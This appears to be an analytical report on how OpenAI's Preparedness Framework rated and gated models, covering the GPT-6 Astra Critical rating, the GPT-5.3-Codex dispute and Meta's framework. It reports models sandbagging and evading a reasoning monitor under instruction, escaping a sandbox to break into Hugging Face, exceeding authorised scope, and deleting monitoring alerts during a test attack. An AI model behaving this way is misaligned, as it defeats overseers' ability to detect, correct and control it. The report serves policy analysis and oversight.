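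OpenAI rated o1 medium in CBRN because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It could not make up for a non-expert's lack of laboratory skills, which would have been more serious. In cybersecurity, o1 solved 13% of the professional-level hacking challenges in up to twelve attempts, and OpenAI rated it low. The *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, covered a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI also rated medium in autonomy.

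| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | low | low | borderline medium | low | medium |
| o1 (December 2024) | low | medium | medium | low | medium |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | low | medium | medium | medium | medium |

The number of medium ratings rose from one to three in about half a year, while the overall rating stayed the same. The increase was visible in the category ratings, which OpenAI published alongside the overall rating.

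OpenAI was supposed to use a model's post-mitigation rating to decide whether it could release the model. For o1, the Safety Advisory Group set all post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation levels, "to err on the side of caution". This was stricter than the beta required, but it didn't prevent the release, because o1 was rated medium before mitigation and the beta allowed OpenAI to release medium-rated models.

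According to the web edition of the o1 card (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI ran the preparedness tests on a near-final version of the model. The released version had some further training in following instructions and formats, and OpenAI judged that the test results still applied to it.

None of these verdicts tested the rule. When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. So there is no evidence on whether the company would have held back a valuable model because of one high rating.

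### Interactions and the final decision

OpenAI acknowledged in the beta that its categories were "likely to interact with each other" and said it had grouped the risks partly for convenience. It gave no method for scoring the interactions.

OpenAI's o3-mini was rated medium in three categories, including persuasion and autonomy, so the highest-category rule gave it medium overall. The rule doesn't account for how these abilities might combine. According to the beta framework, a model with medium persuasion significantly aids typical scams and spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), and a model with medium autonomy may be able to rent a server and complete a chain of tasks. A model with both abilities might write the messages and also run the operation that sends them.

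The ratings don't show whether o3-mini had this combination, because a model can reach medium autonomy either by acquiring resources and completing varied chains of actions or by doing well-specified coding tasks.

OpenAI built some interactions between categories into the level definitions. To rate high in cybersecurity, a model must find and build exploits, or carry out a whole operation, without human intervention, so a cybersecurity test at that level is partly a test of autonomy. Likewise, a model can rate critical in CBRN by completing the work unaided when connected to laboratory equipment. The definitions therefore cover autonomy combined with hacking or weapons work, but only at the top of the scale, and they do not cover persuasion combined with autonomy. OpenAI might have recorded such cases in the "Unknown Unknowns" row, but it never defined levels for that row, and the GPT-4o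 and o1 system cards give ratings only for the four named categories.

The rule was also limited because people could overrule it. The Safety Advisory Group's chair sent a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen), which made the final decision. Leadership could also decide without consulting the group, which could not delay it. The board could reverse leadership's decisions.

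Leadership also had a say in the ratings. In the beta's persuasion example, leadership agrees that the model's rating is now high before approving the plan to address the risk. The same person could therefore approve both the rating and the release. Under the rule, the verdict followed automatically from the ratings, but if leadership doubted a high rating in one category, it could have removed the obstacle to release by accepting medium instead.

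Zvi Mowshowitz's mostly favourable newsletter review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework depends on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. OpenAI promised independent audits of the scorecard tests, which would have made gaming harder. Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI had set the critical thresholds, and the high threshold for autonomy, too high. If he was right, a model could have been rated too low in a category, and its overall rating, which was the highest of its category ratings, could have been too low as a result.

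### What version 2 removed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, has only two levels, High and Critical. It drops the scorecard and the overall rating. Staff now write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report on how well they work. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first that OpenAI published under this version.

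The change log at the end of version 2 gives a reason for dropping low and medium: they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It doesn't mention the overall rating. Without those levels, an overall rating would have added little, since for any model below High it could only have repeated that the model was below High.

OpenAI's reason fits the text of the three baselines. Under them, OpenAI could release a model rated low or medium, and the same rules applied to both. The rules changed only when a model's rating rose from medium to high or from high to critical.

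It fits less well with what OpenAI had written in the o1 card four months earlier. OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safeguards "with a focus on CBRN and Persuasion given these risks recently rose to Medium". It had written new refusal policies for CBRN, trained the model to refuse more political persuasion tasks, and increased its monitoring of users in both areas. No baseline required these measures, but OpenAI had used the rise from low to medium as a signal to start preparing. The medium level therefore had a practical use, although it supposedly had none.

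In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz raised a different objection to dropping the lower levels. He thought they helped people think about how dangerous a model was and gave readers a clear chart. In favor of the change, he conceded that every model is at least low, that everyone had agreed medium models were fit for release, and that any decent model would soon be medium anyway.

He had used the scale himself to estimate the risk level of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. With 1 for low and 4 for critical, he put it at about 2.1 in cybersecurity, 1.7 in CBRN, 1.5 in persuasion and 1.8 in autonomy. His highest figure, 2.2, was for unknown unknowns, which version 2 also dropped as a category. These figures were one person's impressions, and he marked the CBRN one with a question mark. But they show that a four-level scale let an outsider disagree with OpenAI about a model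 long before it became dangerous.

Under version 2, the three models in the table above would all get the same result in every category still tracked if none of their ratings reaches the new High threshold. A reader could find what changed from one model to the next only by comparing individual test scores, and would have to judge without OpenAI's help which differences mattered.

### What the removal changed

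Removing the overall rating did not by itself make release easier. The beta's limit for deployment was medium in every category, so applying that limit to each category separately would have blocked the same models.

Other changes in version 2 did affect what OpenAI may release, including one to how the company shows that its safeguards work. Under the beta, it had to retest the model with its safeguards on and get a rating of medium or below. Version 2 replaced this method, which OpenAI describes as "flawed", with an assessment of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

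Attacking the safeguards directly to see how long they hold makes more sense than testing the model with dangerous questions. A model trained to refuse such questions will do badly on the test, which reveals little about what a determined user could get out of it. But the beta had a written definition of medium in every category, so a critic could compare the safeguarded model with that definition, while "sufficiently minimize" has no comparable scale.

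Mowshowitz was unsure how much had changed. He called the new treatment of High models "a rather large retreat on the commitments", because OpenAI now said openly that it would release models that would be dangerous without safeguards. A few lines later he called it "not a functional change", since in both versions OpenAI's answer to a high risk was to add safeguards until the risk went away. The beta supports the second view, because in its persuasion example OpenAI releases a model that is still rated high before mitigation.

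His more lasting complaint was about who decides whether to train or release a model. He wanted the preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board each to have a veto. Version 2 kept the beta's rule that leadership makes the final decision and can act without the advisory group.

Version 2 changed the outcome most by removing persuasion from the list of categories, because the highest rating depends on which categories are included. OpenAI argued that the risks of persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz replied that no response by society could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests,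 and that people under its influence might not want to stop it.

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had rated above low. Without that category, the old rule would have given GPT-4o an overall rating of low. A future model that could sway a whole country would have failed the beta's deployment baseline until OpenAI reduced the risk to medium. Version 2 has no capability threshold for persuasion that would prevent such a model's deployment.

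## OpenAI's separate category thresholds since April 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the overall rating with separate High and Critical thresholds and separate duties for each of its three tracked categories. The strictest duty, to halt development at Critical, had no practical effect until GPT-6 Astra approached that level in August 2026.

### Thresholds and duties

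OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and it must be possible to trace a path from it to a harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

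OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities, which the beta had rated together with biological and chemical ones, to a list of "Research Categories". It investigates these categories further but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting.

| Category | High | Duties at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
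| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
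| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security | Automates AI research fully, e.g. by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

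At the High threshold, OpenAI's duties depend on the category. A model that is High only in AI self-improvement needs tighter security but no extra safeguards against its users, because OpenAI is worried about a sudden acceleration of research inside the company. Cybersecurity has the longest list of duties, partly because a model that could both hack and act alone for long periods might evade the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

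Version 2 also settles whether one failure stops the whole model. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI can release a model if, for every category i,

rᵢ is below High, or the safeguards for category i are sufficient.

A model with three risks that are each just acceptable passes this test, and no later step adds them up.

### From test scores to a release decision

Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by experts. Its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone don't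 determine it.

Astra's biology rating shows how much room this leaves. OpenAI used four tests for the High level. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions can look less able than it is, so staff also calculated a score that counted refusals as successes:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
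| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three with refusals counted. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High. Version 2 doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass to be High, so a less cautious group could have reached a different decision from the same scores.

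The cybersecurity evidence was mixed too. In OpenAI's own assessment, Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The security company Irregular also tested the model, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the Critical rating even though both conditions for it refer to hardened systems or targets.

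All of these ratings depend on the model doing its best when tested. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming. These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, not that it held back in its own assessment. But if a model did hold back, that could make its ratings in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all too low, and every gate that depends on them wrong.

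Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It contains a list of the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each one, evidence on how well they work, and an assessment of the remaining risk. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but version 2 has none for all the safeguards together. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If not, it can ask for more tests, or recommend better safeguards or a more limited release. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

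Leadership still makes the final decision. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the group's chair, who makes its final decisions when needed. So the person who decides on a release also chooses the people who advise on it, although the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch". This single finding covered Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity and its High rating in biology; the model was below High in self-improvement. OpenAI has published no rule for getting from the separate ratings to a finding about the whole model.

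The biology and cyber defences also overlap. A fast classifier screens conversations for both kinds of content and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer. A method that gets past this system might therefore work in both categories. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to miss the same request. This makes the biology defences more reliable, but it doesn't show how likely the biology and cyber defences are to fail together.

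### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The argument is that such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and so limits how much good its own safeguards can do. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

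- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has acknowledged a change and can partly check how its safeguards compare with a rival's. The condition about overall risk is much harder to check, because version 2 neither defines overall risk nor gives a unit for it. From the context, the term probably means the risk to the world from every developer's models.

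Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%. A rival's release raises it to 3%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3.2%. The extra 0.2 percentage points are a fifteenth of the risk after the rival's release but a fifth of the risk before it, so OpenAI could call the increase meaningful or not depending on which baseline it used. If five developers each added 0.2 points because they judged that too little to matter, together they would raise the risk from 3% to 4%.

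Adjusting safeguards in one category may also affect risk in another. OpenAI would adjust its safeguards only in the capability area concerned, but a model that helps more readily with hacking might help a thief steal another model with dangerous biological knowledge, and an assessment limited to cybersecurity would miss that risk.

OpenAI could apply the condition without measuring the total if it estimated how much the change adds and decided beforehand how large an increase it would accept, and from what baseline. Version 2 sets no such limit. As written, the condition states what OpenAI must believe before it weakens a safeguard, but outsiders have no way to test that belief.

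Rivals' models can also influence ordinary decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's release look more acceptable without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not cite the marginal-risk clause when it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

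### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to much smaller disasters than version 2 does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

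The framework has three tiers for cyber offence and CBRN. Tier 2 closely matches the High threshold in version 2, and tier 3 matches Critical. Tier 1 describes weaker models, which version 2 had stopped rating. For example, a tier 1 model may give material technical help to attackers who use known methods.

OpenAI removed its persuasion category in 2025 and has since added a similar one, manipulation, which has no tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. Loss of control has three tiers, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. A tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade monitoring of its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade such monitoring when told to, but the Preparedness ratings in its system card cover only the three categories of version 2.

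To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it documents why and what conditions might invalidate that justification.

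The framework doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, either in one category or in total. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, so it may have the inputs to calculate total expected harm, but the framework doesn't include that calculation. The framework could also have accounted for total risk more simply by requiring a wider safety margin for a model close to the next tier in several categories, but it doesn't specify the size of the margin.

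### GPT-6 Astra and the duty to halt

When OpenAI wrote version 2, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026, the framework still had no standard for Critical models, and its appendix on safeguards covered only High models.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra's cyber capability | Work on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses activities that do not meet its new security requirements |
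| 18 August | May be Critical | Some training and testing continues; many workloads and the largest planned training run are on hold |
| 28 August | May be Critical | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI announces that the safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI releases Astra |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced requirements that included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of Astra's weights, and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also stressed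 it had not classified the model as Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more detail. If a monitor found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. These precautions used computing power and delayed training, but not all of them came from the Critical clause, since the two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

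It is debatable whether any of this was the halt that version 2 requires. OpenAI never announced a stop to all development of Astra. Training that met the new requirements continued, and the large run restarted four days before the company declared the model Critical. If "halt further development" means that all work stops until OpenAI has a complete Critical standard, the company does not seem to have complied.

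In OpenAI's defence, the duty lasts only until the company specifies a standard, and the clause doesn't require it to publish that standard. OpenAI had security requirements by 7 August and paused the work that didn't meet them. It could also argue that the clause didn't apply until it formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. That argument is weaker because version 2 also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and the Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule that out.

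The more lenient reading is consistent with the text, but it makes the duty easy to meet. OpenAI could end a halt by writing its own standard, and if it did so after building the model, it could fit the standard to the safeguards it already has.

### The Critical standard

The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a short passage in *Path to Astra*, which appeared on the day OpenAI declared the model Critical. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. It also requires OpenAI to hold the model to a very high standard of alignment, with further safeguards that quickly detect and contain any misaligned action that could cause significant harm.

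These requirements describe what the safeguards should achieve but don't specify what evidence would be enough. For instance, OpenAI reported how often Astra refused jailbreak requests, but not what refusal rate would have been too low. The security measures of 7 and 18 August are more concrete. Together with the passage in *Path to Astra*, they give a fair idea of what OpenAI did for this model, but readers have to piece together the standard from three announcements.

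The passage also applies only to cybersecurity. OpenAI is still preparing for Critical models in biology. It is developing four scenarios for that level and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. If a model reached Critical in biology or self-improvement, OpenAI would again have to halt until it had specified a standard for that category too.

### Comparing the releases with the beta's limit

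Under the beta framework, OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below after mitigation. Astra's Critical rating corresponds to the beta's pre-mitigation rating, so it doesn't show that Astra would have failed this test.

The version of Astra that ordinary users get might have passed under the beta. It completed only 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits and 7.4% of requests to simulate attacks on a system. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9%. The beta would have let OpenAI count restricted access as a mitigation, but the company would still have had to argue that the risk from vetted defenders was medium at most.

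The beta also asked for dependable evidence that a model with a critical pre-mitigation rating would not start critical-level tasks unless told to. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind from tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a 9 September revision of the system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

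GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit security flaws, is harder to reconcile with the beta. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, an access level for authorised work such as penetration testing. Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

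According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including tasks that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI monitors the model for actions outside the user's authorisation, protects accounts against stolen credentials and blocks some high-risk requests. In a test with a tempting target outside the assigned task, the model left the target alone 99.93% of the time, and 100% of the time when it had safety instructions.

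Customers use GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits, so OpenAI cannot rely on refusals as much as it does for Astra, and who gets access matters more. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to argue that careful vetting and monitoring lowered the risk two levels, from critical to medium. Version 2 requires only that such measures sufficiently minimise the risk, which OpenAI can argue without naming a level.

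The answer may also change as more people get access. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. Version 2 requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promised rewrite

OpenAI has also held back a model because of how it behaved, which the High and Critical thresholds don't cover because they describe what a model is able to do. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

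Version 2 lets the Safety Advisory Group consider such evidence when it assesses safeguards. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI can claim "instruction alignment", meaning that the model consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm. A model that strays outside its authorised scope undermines that claim. OpenAI may have reasoned this way, but the decision reportedly depended on the model's behaviour and apparently not on any new capability rating. A rule that compared only capability ratings would have treated GPT-6.1 Astra like GPT-6 Astra if their ratings were the same, so judgement led to more caution here than such a rule would have.

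In August, OpenAI acknowledged that version 2 was no longer enough and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reported that a new version was in preparation.

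OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers some of the same topics, but it describes how the company reviews its combined protections at each stage and is not a new version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 by the time it released GPT-6 Cyber. By then, it had released two Critical models under a framework it had expected to update before releasing the first.

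## Rules that require several capabilities at once

OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each category, and a High rating in any one of them triggers duties. Each category OpenAI adds therefore gives a model another way to trigger them. When a rule instead requires several capabilities at once, each capability added to the rule makes its duties harder to trigger.

Testing errors widen the difference between a rule that requires several capabilities together and a rule that requires any one of them. A developer that chooses the first will miss more dangerous models but have fewer false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a model for three capabilities, and each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the model has all three, all the tests will be positive in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of cases, and at least one will be positive in 99.9%. If the model has none of them,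 at least one test will still be positive in 27.1% of cases, but all three will be positive in only 0.1%.

Meta built its 2025 framework around rules that require several capabilities at once. OpenAI says version 2 of its Preparedness Framework also contains such a rule, but its critics think the text doesn't support this.

### Two readings of OpenAI's cybersecurity duty

Version 2 has a table of the risks and OpenAI's duties at each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI describes two risks. The first is that a model automates existing kinds of attack and greatly increases their number. The second arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", when a model that can bypass sandboxes and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

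One duty in the next column is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards should stop a model that pursues harmful actions of its own accord. The duty does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it. The two readings are:

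| Reading | What triggers the duty | If nobody knows whether the model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | High cyber capability | The duty applies |
| Joint | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | The duty does not apply until someone shows the autonomy |

The joint reading has some support. OpenAI headed the column of duties "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each duty presumably addresses a risk listed beside it. The misalignment duty addresses the second risk. That risk requires autonomy, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape from a sandbox and stay hidden.

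But OpenAI put the condition in the column of risks, not in the duty. Elsewhere in version 2, it did write a joint condition. For long-range autonomy, one of its research categories, the planned response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if an autonomous model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity duty is also read as joint, it largely repeats this response, although OpenAI calls the response only "potential" and may have wanted a firmer version for cybersecurity.

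The appendix on safeguards is harder to reconcile with the joint reading. It lists several claims OpenAI can use to show it has met the misalignment duty, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI would have little use for that claim if the duty never applied to models without that capability. The unconditional reading therefore fits the text better.

Both readings would exempt a model that clearly lacks autonomy. Under the unconditional reading, though, OpenAI has to produce evidence that the model lacks it.

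### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

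OpenAI reached that rating through another joint condition. It had looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested each skill separately, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on OpenAI's benchmark for that skill, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

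The High rating raised the question of whether misalignment safeguards were required. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It then explained in a note that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

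The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework. If true, this would also breach SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Its spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

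The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

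Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own findings. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its model met the disputed condition, all before outsiders could object.

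### How autonomous was GPT-5.3-Codex?

Some of the best evidence for autonomy comes from OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of them, it had to control a machine over unreliable connections, which took a lot of waiting and trial and error. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model do this reliably, and said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

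The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

The model also tampered with monitoring. In one simulated attack, it set off too many alerts to be allowed to finish. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the attack. This shows some of the skill the model would need to evade monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model would turn against its developer, because OpenAI had told it to carry out an attack.

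Other evidence suggests that the model is less capable. OpenAI counted a simulated attack as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. When Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up against instructions, and the testers had to make it continue.

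This evidence does not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for that capability. OpenAI proceeded as if the model lacked it, even though it had responded to its uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity capability by assuming a High rating.

OpenAI could answer that the two cases differ because the model passed all the cyber tests but did not show autonomy in the proxy tests for it. The proxy results suggest that autonomy is less likely, but they are weak grounds for ruling it out because proxy tests can miss the capability.

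Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also warned that gains in sabotage ability may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo instructed it to sabotage another model's training, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on the model's inability to cause harm, but OpenAI also cited monitoring that suggested a low tendency to misbehave. Apollo found little covert deception, and its sabotage tasks were too short to measure long-range autonomy.

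### What the Hugging Face break-in added

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

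The break-in doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an older model. But OpenAI could no longer use its earlier defence for the July models. They had strong cyber skills and had completed an attack without a person directing it, so they appear to have met both parts of the joint condition. On either reading, OpenAI then needed safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It could still have argued that a test is not a deployment, since version 2 doesn't define "deployment".

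Timing is a more serious problem for the joint reading. OpenAI had no reliable test for autonomy, so the clearest evidence of autonomy came from an incident that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. By Astra's release in September, the company had monitors that could stop a model's work as well as review it.

The break-in also led several experts to ask whether the models were Critical. Nolan asked OpenAI, which did not answer directly but promised a technical report. Johnston thought that the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One of the two routes to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The other route requires a novel attack on a hardened target,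 given only a general goal, and doesn't mention severity. Each qualifier within a route in effect adds a condition that the evidence must meet, and having a second route makes the level easier to reach.

### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to cause that outcome. It then identifies the "enabling capabilities" a model would need in each scenario.

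In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills learn enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta gave three examples of capabilities that would enable this: graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts.

Meta first tested whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present" and strong enough. If so, it ran further tests to find out whether the model could make the scenario possible. If not, it continued training and monitoring the model.

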